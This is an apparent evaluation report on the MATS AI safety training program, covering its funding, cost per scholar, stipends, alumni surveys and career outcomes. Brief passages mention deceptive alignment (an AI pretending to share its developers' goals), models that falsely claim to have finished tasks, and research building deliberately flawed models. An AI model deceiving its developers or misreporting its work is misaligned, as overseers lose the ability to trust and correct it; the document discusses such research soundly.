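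The figure for the May 2025 grant comes from an aggregator of grant data, not from the funder, but MATS's records support it. On July 23, 2025, MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving. This is $20 less than half of $23,648,000, and the difference looks like a bank fee. The amount suggests that a second payment of about the same size was due in 2026.

This grant was nearly twice as large as all the earlier ones in the table combined. It also let MATS plan further ahead, because the program could promise places to mentors without first raising the money for each cohort.

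MATS received another $8.2 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, in two payments in May and one in September. MATS gives no purpose for these payments, but some of the May money may have been for the winter research costs.

### A surplus in 2024

The best evidence on MATS's spending is its tax return for 2024, which is available in detail on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' filings. The return is based on accounts audited by an outside accountant, unlike most other figures about MATS.

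MATS took in $6,308,393 and spent $2,926,442. Salaries and benefits were 44% of its spending, including $123,879 for Kidd and $112,551 for Smith. About $1 million, or 34%, went to "program specific expenses", which probably included much of the scholars' housing and food. MATS made no grants to individuals, which confirms that it did not pay the stipends.

In its return, MATS attributed $1,191,653 of its spending to the program and almost as much, $1,024,181, to "general programs and events held for alumni". Alumni events seem unlikely to have cost that much, so MATS may have included the extension in the second figure, since its participants had already completed the main program.

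In autumn 2024, Kidd was asking for donations to enlarge the summer 2025 cohort. MATS ended the year with $3.2 million in cash, more than it had spent all year, but donors had restricted $2.9 million of its $3.4 million in net assets to particular purposes, such as the winter cohort that was about to start. The other $438,643 would have paid for 12 more scholars at the $35,000 each that Kidd quoted, if MATS had kept nothing in reserve.

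The tax return also supports MATS's published list of donors. The cash donations on the list for 2024 total $6,248,394, about $60,000 less than the revenue on the return, because the return includes $60,000 that MATS was owed at the end of the year.

### How much depends on one funder

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
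| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | none |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | none | $289,000 |
| All others | $122,365 | $140,694 |
| Total cash donations | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

Coefficient Giving's true share in 2024 may have been well above 65%. It gave BERI $2.6 million for MATS in November 2023, so some or all of the $1.5 million that BERI passed on could have come from that grant. If all of it did, Coefficient Giving's share was 89%.

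This dependence can be easy to miss in charity databases. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile for fundraisers with an AI-written summary, describes MATS as having several significant funders, none of which provided half of its revenue. The summary is wrong, because the same profile lists a largest grant of more than $4 million, which is over half of the $6.3 million total revenue.

Under the US tax test for charities, 93% of MATS's support counted as public, but this does not mean that MATS could easily have replaced its main funder, Coefficient Giving. A charity can generally count each donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of its total support, but it can count gifts from other public charities in full. Coefficient Giving's 2024 money reached MATS through a public charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so MATS counted all of it, as is normal. MATS excluded only $457,832,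 the part of the Founders Pledge donation above the 2% limit.

Donations from everyone else in 2025 came to $879,694. At $35,000 per scholar, that would have paid for 25 of the year's 175 scholars, or about 12 without BERI's money.

### The smaller donors

In late 2024, MATS named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, DALHAP Investments, Craig Falls, the Foresight Institute and several donors on Manifund as past funders besides Open Philanthropy. DALHAP and Falls don't appear on MATS's list of donations since it became independent. They probably gave earlier, through BERI, but they could instead have given through an intermediary such as Vanguard Charitable, which sent MATS $44,000 in 2024.

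The Foresight Institute gave $70,000 in June 2024. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, gave $584,000 on December 27, 2024, by far the largest gift from any donor other than Coefficient Giving and BERI. In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $68,294 and Tanmay Khattar, an individual donor, gave $12,000.

Small donors mattered more when MATS was short of money. They paid for about an eighth of the winter 2023–24 cohort through Manifund. Between November 2024 and May 2025, MATS received only $18,765 from Manifund, about half the cost of one scholar.

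AI companies have contributed computing rather than cash. Anthropic gave credits worth an estimated $35,000 in late 2024, Google gave $100,000 worth in November 2025, and OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex worth $120,000 in March 2026. Thinking Machines, another AI developer, gave research grants as credits, to which MATS assigned no value. These companies have an interest in MATS because they hire researchers and several employ its mentors. But the gifts are small; Google's equaled about 0.5% of MATS's cash donations that year.

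MATS has not listed any cash donations for 2026, so it is unclear whether its dependence on Coefficient Giving has changed. The two-year grant, worth $11.8 million a year, would probably not cover its current plans. Three cohorts a year, longer extensions and the Residency, whose salaries could reach $8.6 million, would cost far more. MATS could have made up the difference with the other $8.2 million it received from Coefficient Giving in 2025, or raised new money.

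### Cost per scholar before and after May 2025

Dividing grants by scholars gives a rough cost per scholar for each period. The table includes only money that Open Philanthropy recommended mainly to run the cohorts, except where it also includes research costs. The last row uses half of the two-year grant and the two cohorts that began in the following 12 months.

| Cohorts | Grants counted | Scholars | Grant money per scholar |
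|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | $3.37 million | 63 | $53,600 |
| 6.0 and 7.0 | $5.76 million | about 167 | $34,500 |
| 6.0 and 7.0, with research costs | $8.09 million | about 167 | $48,400 |
| 8.0 and 9.0 | $11.82 million | about 179 | $66,000 |

The first figure is probably too high, because BERI may have passed some of that money on to MATS for later use. It is also an average that includes staff and other fixed costs, while the $22,400 that Manifund donors paid for each additional scholar was the cost of slightly enlarging an existing cohort. If the $660,000 grant was separate from the pair, the third figure rises to $52,400.

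AI Safety Support paid the stipends for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 from its own $2.38 million, while MATS directly received $3.38 million in grants, or about $20,000 per scholar. Counting only the direct grants would greatly overstate the increase, because the cost per scholar would seem to have more than tripled.

The $34,500 and $66,000 figures are not comparable if the newer grant also pays for extensions. Three-quarters of the summer 2025 cohort continued for six months. At MATS's August 2026 extension stipend of $7,680 a month, 75 people would receive about $3.5 million over that time. That is $35,000 for each of the 98 scholars who started, more than the difference between the two figures. The actual cost may have been lower, because the 2025 stipend may have been smaller.

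Cost per week in the program is a fairer comparison. The earlier grants paid for ten weeks per scholar, at about $3,450 a week. Scholars in the summer 2025 cohort averaged about 30 weeks, including the extension. If the winter 2026 cohort was similar and the two-year grant covered everything, the cost was about $2,200 a week. Adding the September 2025 payment of $3.6 million would raise it to about $2,900, still below the earlier rate.

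The grants are not good evidence that the cost of supporting a scholar for a given length of time doubled. They also don't prove that MATS became more efficient. An extension week may be cheaper because scholars need less from their mentors and the program holds fewer events, and some of the money may have come from elsewhere.

MATS's 2025 tax return should help, because stipends paid as grants to individuals would appear on a separate line. The latest return on Siviq is the one for 2024.

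### What a scholar now receives

MATS has raised its stipend as its budget has grown. In 2024 scholars received $4,800 a month, which MATS calculated as four weeks at $30 an hour. Scholars who start in January 2027 will receive $6,400 a month, or $40 an hour on the same basis. MATS had dropped the $40 rate after summer 2023 because it was short of money.

The program has also grown from ten weeks in winter 2023–24 to 12. Scholars then earned $12,000 in total. The new stipend comes to $19,200 if MATS pays for three four-week months, or about $17,700 if it pays by the calendar month. Housing, meals and travel are still free, so most scholars can save more of the stipend than they could of an ordinary salary of the same size.

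The old argument for a lower stipend was that it left money for more scholars. Paying 100 scholars an extra $10 an hour for 12 weeks costs $480,000, enough to fund about seven more scholars at $66,000 each. Losing those places was serious when MATS was turning away good applicants for lack of money. It matters less if highly rated mentors are now scarcer than money, because MATS could not easily find mentors for the additional scholars.

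A higher stipend may also attract people who would have to give up more to attend. One alumnus told MATS they would have come without a stipend, but that offering one showed the program was serious and expected serious people, not just new graduates with nothing else to do.

Computing can now cost more than the stipend. In the January 2027 cohort, scholars in technical streams can spend up to $16,000 a month on it, and those in non-technical streams up to $8,000. A technical scholar who used the full allowance for three four-week months would spend $48,000, two and a half times the stipend, and 100 such scholars would spend $4.8 million.

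Few scholars are likely to need the maximum every month. Proving theorems about agents may take little computing, but training models or running thousands of tests on them could easily take a great deal. The allowance lets scholars attempt experiments that would otherwise be practical mainly at an AI company. It also makes the cost per scholar vary much more, so the average will be less informative.

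### What should the money buy?

The comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* include an argument about whether MATS was the best use of donors' money. Akash, who wanted more policy research, said that if he funded MATS, he would ask whether training people for the leading AI companies was the most valuable thing it could do.

Kidd answered that a shortage of mentors rather than money was limiting MATS's governance work. If ERA, the fellowship that Akash had praised, closed, MATS would try to support many of its governance mentors. Kidd's answer is persuasive about the next grant, since more money would not have produced more mentors, but less so about the existing budget, because a funder could still have preferred to give some of that money to ERA.

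Kidd and a commenter also disagreed about how hard it was to raise money for new organizations. The commenter estimated that $300,000 would pay for three people and their computing for about nine months, and thought this was a reasonable amount to raise. Kidd agreed that this amount, though on the low side, might be enough for a small organization, but questioned whether it was easy to find.

The same $300,000 would have paid for 13 more MATS scholars at the $22,400 per scholar that Manifund donors had paid. Whether that was a better use of the money depends on what the field lacked. If organizations were struggling to find good researchers, 13 more scholars could have been very valuable. If trained people were already struggling to find jobs, as several of the 2024 extension scholars were, a new employer might have done more good.

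A third commenter argued that donors influenced who came to MATS. The commenter said funding had strongly favored the kinds of research that AI companies can do, so MATS drew from people already inclined to work at those companies. This argument has some support in MATS's own statement that donors' enthusiasm for particular mentors affected how many scholars it could accept.

The concern mattered more in 2025, when nearly all of MATS's money came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. If it misjudged which research was promising, MATS had few other donors who could correct the mistake. Two changes reduce the risk. Outside advisers now rate prospective mentors, although some of them work for grantmakers. The two-year grant also means MATS no longer needs its main funder's approval for every new group of mentors. But the funder can reconsider when the grant ends, and by then MATS will be paying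 for three cohorts a year and a much larger staff.

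## Where alumni went: surveys and counts from 2024 to 2026

Donors paid for MATS so that more people would work on AI safety. The usual evidence that this happened is the share of former scholars who are still in the field, which MATS has put at between 75% and 80%. The three main figures cover different groups of people:

| Date | Group | Share working on AI safety | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 people who finished by summer 2023 | 78% | Survey |
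| Autumn 2025 | People who finished before 2025 | 80% | Probably a search of public information |
| August 2026 | People who finished before 2026 | 75% | Probably the same |

### The 2024 survey of 72 alumni

In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts what they had done since the program. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful.

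The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni and about 85 did not reply. The 78% who worked on alignment were 56 people. The true share was therefore between 36%, if none of the 85 worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78%. For example, it would have been 60% if 38 of the 85 worked on alignment.

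The categories were also broad. One alumnus was a graduate student at Oxford continuing research begun at MATS, and another worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A third was a postdoc in another subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. Independent research could be precarious. One person had applied for safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference.

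MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, but later lowered this to 1.4%. It told a reader that the first figure had wrongly included two people from later cohorts and two who answered after it had closed the data. Adding back the two late replies would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because other alumni had also replied late. That is reasonable, but one or two people can greatly change a rate this small. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a company gives a model most of its general abilities, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was helping to start safety companies at an incubator.

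Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When MATS asked these job seekers how it had helped them, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize, and 8% said it had not helped.

Of the 72 respondents, 49 (68%) had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often share work without peer review. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This can't be 78% of all 72 respondents (56 people), because only 49 had published. If it is 78% of those 49, it is about 38 people, or roughly half of all respondents. The figure also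 combines "probably" with the weaker answer "possibly".

When alumni rated parts of the program, 82% said their peers had provided a significant part of its value or more, compared with 72% for mentorship. Most (63%) had met a research collaborator through MATS, but 46% still wanted introductions to collaborators, and 39% wanted job recommendations.

A few people thought MATS had set them back. One had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. A third left MATS feeling that they did not belong in AI safety and became less involved in it.

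### The 80% figure

MATS knew that the survey was incomplete. In late 2024, Kidd wrote in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that MATS was looking up where every alumnus worked, which was usually public, and would publish the results separately. The following autumn, MATS announced that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, a figure that probably came from that search.

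A search of public profiles is better evidence than a survey because it does not depend on who chooses to reply. But profiles go out of date, and someone has to judge whether, for example, a doctoral student whose thesis is partly about interpretability works on AI safety. The percentage also depends on how MATS treated people it couldn't trace. There were between about 267 and 305 alumni from before 2025, depending on whether one uses MATS's running totals or its cohort sizes, so every ten people in doubt could change the result by three or four percentage points.

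MATS wrote that the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". Since 80% of all alumni is only 214 to 244 people, that count must include nearly all the alumni working in the field, not only those at the eight named employers.

Kidd gave a partial breakdown in late 2025, in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Of the alumni working on AI safety, 27% were at for-profit companies, including small safety start-ups and frontier labs. They made up 22% of all alumni, or about 60 to 67 people. The other 73%, or 58% of all alumni, must have been at nonprofits, universities or government bodies, or working independently. Kidd estimated that about 2% of all alumni, or five or six people, worked on capabilities at frontier labs.

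The number working on capabilities anywhere was probably much higher. In March 2026, a commenter on the essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) wrote that MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The commenter was evidently from MATS, since they referred to "our alumni". If 80% worked on safety, about 10% worked on capabilities. This is consistent with the 2% figure if most of the capabilities jobs were at other companies, such as those building AI products, but that figure alone gives too favorable a picture.

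### The 2025 survey of 123 alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. That is about 28% of the 446 alumni mentioned in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The response rate in 2024 was 46%. In its later analysis, MATS warned that the replies came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni.

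MATS broke down the results for 106 of the respondents, by the last cohort or extension each had joined. The groups are small, so the table below combines them:

| Last cohort, including its extension | Respondents | Published research after MATS | Had a paper at a top conference | Received funding after MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2024 | 43 | 79% | 47% | 77% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% |
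| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% |
| All | 106 | 64% | 33% | 46% |

The newer cohorts had less time to publish, so their lower figures don't mean they were weaker. Summer 2025 scholars had only just finished the main program. Ten respondents came from the winter 2023–24 cohort, whose mentors had thought 77% of scholars could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year. Seven of the ten had a top-conference paper. That is encouraging, but they had about 18 months rather than a year, they were not necessarily first authors, and ten volunteers are a poor sample of 63 scholars.

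MATS suggested treating the survey as an upper bound on its impact. This is sensible given the selection of respondents, but MATS counted missing answers as "no", so some percentages may be too low for the people who replied.

The figures on employers are not usable. According to MATS's table, about 95% of the 106 worked at an AI safety organization and about 81% at a frontier lab. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at a frontier lab, even though the extension had barely begun. MATS's commentary below the table gives the share at safety organizations as "50–80%+". MATS probably miscoded the answers.

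Alumni also told MATS how it had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Alumni named skills more often than any other single answer. MATS concluded that they named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this holds only if the next three answers are added together, and the same person could have given all three. This matters because better skills make someone a better researcher, while a stronger resume mainly helps that person get a job ahead of someone else.

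### Why 80% became 75%

By August 2026, MATS was reporting that 75% of alumni who had finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security, and that figure was still on its website in December. It is five points lower than the earlier figure, but it also covers the two cohorts of 2025, which had 175 scholars.

If 80% of alumni from the first six cohorts were still in the field, then an estimated 66% of the 2025 scholars were too. The first eight cohorts had about 480 scholars, and 75% of them is 360. The first six had about 305, and 80% of them is 244. That leaves 116 of the 175 scholars from 2025. Using MATS's lower running totals gives 68%.

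The estimate is fragile because it assumes that the older alumni's rate has not changed since 2025. If some of them had left the field, the rate for newer alumni would be higher than estimated. If the older group's rate had also fallen to 75%, the two groups would not differ. Even with no change among the older alumni, the rate for 2025 scholars could be anywhere from 55% to 78% if MATS rounded both percentages to the nearest five.

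A lower rate among recent scholars would be unsurprising, because they had less time to find work and employers were telling MATS that they had little room for junior researchers.

### What employers wanted in late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government. MATS chose the organizations and summarized impressions from the interviews without counting how many people held each view. Fewer of the interviews were about governance, so the findings on technical research are more reliable.

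The main obstacle to hiring was a shortage of senior people who could supervise junior ones. MATS exists because of the same shortage, but it provides supervision only until the program ends. Employers then need someone to supervise the scholars daily, and more money does not quickly produce more supervisors. Many organizations therefore hired only people who needed little supervision. Some larger ones had senior staff to spare, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

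Employers who couldn't risk a bad hire wanted to have worked with the candidate, or to have a recommendation from someone whose judgment they knew. They trusted such evidence more than interviews, credentials or even publications. MATS provides this kind of evidence, since a mentor watches a scholar work for three months or more and often knows the people who are hiring.

Frontier companies had two kinds of safety job. Researchers tested new ideas, while engineers built those ideas into products without making the models worse at other things, such as coding or following instructions. The companies mostly filled the engineering jobs with existing staff, who knew their systems and had years of experience, so former scholars had a realistic chance mainly at the research jobs. This may help explain why MATS found no clear case of a spring 2024 extension scholar who had planned to join a frontier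 lab and then did so.

The interviewees also thought AI was making it harder for beginners to get hired. Experienced engineers could see when AI-written code was badly designed, but junior ones often accepted it and produced programs that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

MATS sorts researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an established research agenda, "connectors" come up with new agendas, and "amplifiers" manage projects and help others do research. In 2025, technical employers wanted iterators most, but the majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. If they are right, scholars who only learn to carry out a mentor's project will find it harder to get work. MATS told a reader that it had not systematically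 checked the predictions in its similar 2024 study, but thought the categories had held up well.

Governance employers often met technically strong candidates who did not understand how government makes decisions. They thought people learned this mostly by working in government, so they considered a policy paper written during a fellowship a poor substitute.

Employers disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some said three months was often too short to tell whether someone could do research independently or did well only under close supervision. MATS's longer extension may help with this. Others preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

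They also suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each scholar's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort, and MATS already collects mentors' ratings. But one interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant, and mentors who want their scholars to get jobs might do the same, so employers would need to know how each mentor rated other scholars.

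Competition for jobs was probably increasing. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that applications from prospective scholars were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from mentors by 2.2, while the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by 1.25. He thought the field needed more founders to close the gap.

### Organizations founded by alumni

MATS reported in autumn 2025 that 10% of its alumni from before 2025, about 27 to 31 people, had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. These start-ups included Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. The 10% leaves out founders whose organizations had closed, so it understates the share of alumni who had ever co-founded one. By August 2026, MATS counted more than 30 initiatives founded by alumni.

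Several founders had described MATS's part in their organizations in the 2024 survey:

| Organization | What its founder told MATS |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | It would not exist without MATS |
| Cadenza Labs | Probably no version of it would have happened otherwise |
| PRISM Eval | Possibly no version would have happened; MATS sped it up by more than six months and made it much better |
| Timaeus | Very hard to say; something like its research agenda would probably have appeared, but more than a year later |

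Apollo is the best-documented case. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told his story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Someone gave him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to work on AI safety. By 2022 he was doing safety research on the side with a personal grant. He paused his PhD to join MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest danger was deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was testing models for it. He also ran experiments, developed an agenda and found his first colleagues while at MATS.

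Hobbhahn said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But he also credited his earlier grant, encouragement from his mentor Evan Hubinger and others in the Bay Area, and the donors who gave Apollo its starting capital. Each may have been necessary, so if MATS and the grantmaker both counted Apollo as their own achievement, it would be counted twice.

Kidd was more modest than some of the founders. He wrote that he had done little for them beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting anyone interested to talk to him. He expected most had already wanted to start something.

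The quality of new organizations also matters more than their number. Neel Nanda, replying to Kidd, thought founding was very hard and generally recommended it only to people with experience in the field. He expected most attempts to start a mechanistic interpretability organization to fail. Another commenter worried that founders who look to incubators and investors for ideas would start a fifth company to evaluate AI models, when the field really needed work nobody had thought of. Kidd answered that only three or four evaluation organizations were of a decent size, so another would have plenty to do.

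### What did MATS cause?

None of the surveys has a comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of MATS training from the effect of selecting promising people. This problem has grown as the program has become more selective. According to Kidd, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% by summer 2025.

Scholars' predictions also suggest that MATS doesn't account for the whole 75% to 80%, since at least 37% of the winter 2023–24 cohort expected to do alignment research even without MATS. Those predictions covered only that winter, not the scholars' careers.

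Kidd has argued that the alternative to MATS was worse than critics assume. He said many rejected applicants were skilled researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who couldn't find anything better to do. He thought the right comparison was a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes a mentor will answer their emails. His account fits what employers told MATS about their lack of supervisors, but it isn't based on a follow-up of rejected applicants. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis would be better than one by MATS.

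A 2023 Open Philanthropy survey, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, asked 329 people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Only six (2%) named MATS, while 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had just started, so it provides little evidence about today's much larger program. The funder also found some respondents through the organizations it supported, so the sample was not random. Still, the results fit the idea that MATS mostly helps people who already want to work on AI safety become researchers.

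Adam Kaufman's path shows why individual cases are hard to interpret. He joined an AI safety group at Harvard and, at one of its retreats, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. He thought the group, his conversation with Shlegeris and the chance to intern at Redwood had all been important. Without MATS, Shlegeris might have taken him on as an ordinary intern, or might not have had the time.

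MATS probably made the most difference to people who lacked the usual credentials. For example, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, wrote in a testimonial for MATS that he could hardly recognize the person he had been eight months earlier. But organizations choose favorable testimonials for their own websites.

A scholar who got a safety job only because of MATS may still not add a researcher to the field. If employers can supervise only a fixed number of junior people, each scholar they hire takes a place that someone else would have filled. MATS's contribution is then the difference between the scholar and the next-best candidate. That contribution is larger when scholars start new organizations, do research independently, or become good enough to supervise others.

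MATS could now get a rough estimate of what the program adds by following the people on the summer 2026 waiting list who did not get a place, and comparing their jobs and papers after two years with those of the lowest-ranked scholars. This would be far more informative than another survey of alumni, even with two limitations. Mentors ranked the scholars higher, so the groups would not be identical, and some people on the waiting list would get in later, since MATS often accepts people who have applied several times.

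Kidd has suggested a long-term comparison of MATS with other programs, such as SPAR. He would bet that the average MATS scholar has much more research impact than the average SPAR participant, but acknowledged that a difference could have many other causes. SPAR is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend, so it attracts different people. The MATS waiting list would be a better comparison because everyone on it also wanted a place at MATS.

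MATS very likely changed some careers and helped create at least one important organization. Between 75% and 80% of alumni work in AI safety, but the share who do so because of MATS is probably well below that, and nobody has measured it yet.

### Is a job at a frontier lab a success?

MATS counts safety work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as work on AI safety. Some people in the field think those jobs do more harm than good, because the same companies are building the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

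Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, argued in reply to *AI safety undervalues founders* that the main achievement of safety researchers so far was to produce evidence that alignment is difficult. He thought AI companies had undone much of this by hiring so many of these researchers, which put pressure on people to understate the risks. On this view, a program that sends more researchers to them would make the problem worse, however good their work.

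Another commenter described how a program can have the opposite of its intended effect. From 2018 to 2020, the commenter had helped MIRI recruit people through workshops on AI risk. The clearest effect was on one participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter said that in Kidd's position they would be very alarmed to have 27% of the alumni in AI safety working at for-profit companies.

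Kidd replied that very few alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs or worked at OpenAI, and that he did not think safety work at Anthropic was worthless. But OpenAI had a better reputation in the AI safety community at the time of the workshops, and he accepted that a company MATS alumni were joining now might lose its good reputation too. He thought the field had to grow to solve alignment in time, even though some people would end up doing harmful work.

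Supporters sometimes argue that MATS could improve the balance between safety and capabilities researchers even if half its alumni went into capabilities. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would fall from ten to seven.

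The arithmetic is right, but if the extra 500 capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer, a better ratio might not make up for the time safety researchers lose. Another commenter objected that some safety work should count partly as capabilities work, because making today's models behave well also makes them easier to sell and develop further, and may not solve the problem for much more powerful models.

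There is a good practical argument for working on today's models anyway. Current models often write insecure code or falsely claim to have finished a task, so a developer who catches one doing so can't tell whether it is careless or deliberately deceptive. One commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that if models normally behaved better, real deception would stand out, and monitoring systems could react to smaller warning signs. The commenter also thought careful work of this kind had a better than even chance of producing AI systems trustworthy enough to help align their successors. The main drawback was that it could make the companies look more responsible than they are. That drawback will matter more to someone who thinks these methods have little chance of working on much more capable systems.

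People's motives matter more if they join a company with incentives to build stronger models. Habryka claimed that half of recent scholars could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, and that the quality of the typical scholar had fallen. Kidd thought the first claim was wrong. He said scholars' technical ability had risen steadily, citing mentors' ratings among other measures, although MATS's later analysis found that overall ratings had been flat since summer 2024. Kidd agreed that many mentors now cared more about research skills than about knowledge of AI strategy, and thought this was good.

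A scholar who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 said the earlier cohort had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. In the 2025 cohort, the scholar said, a few people seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, while most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, but it does not support Habryka's figure of half.

Whether alumni at frontier labs count as successes depends largely on their jobs. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic to build deliberately flawed models, so that researchers could study how such flaws arise and how to remove them. Two others at the same company worked on pretraining. MATS could help settle part of the dispute by publishing how many alumni work at each frontier lab and how many of them do safety research, build safeguards into products or work on capabilities.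 People who disagree about the labs could then apply their own judgments to the same numbers.
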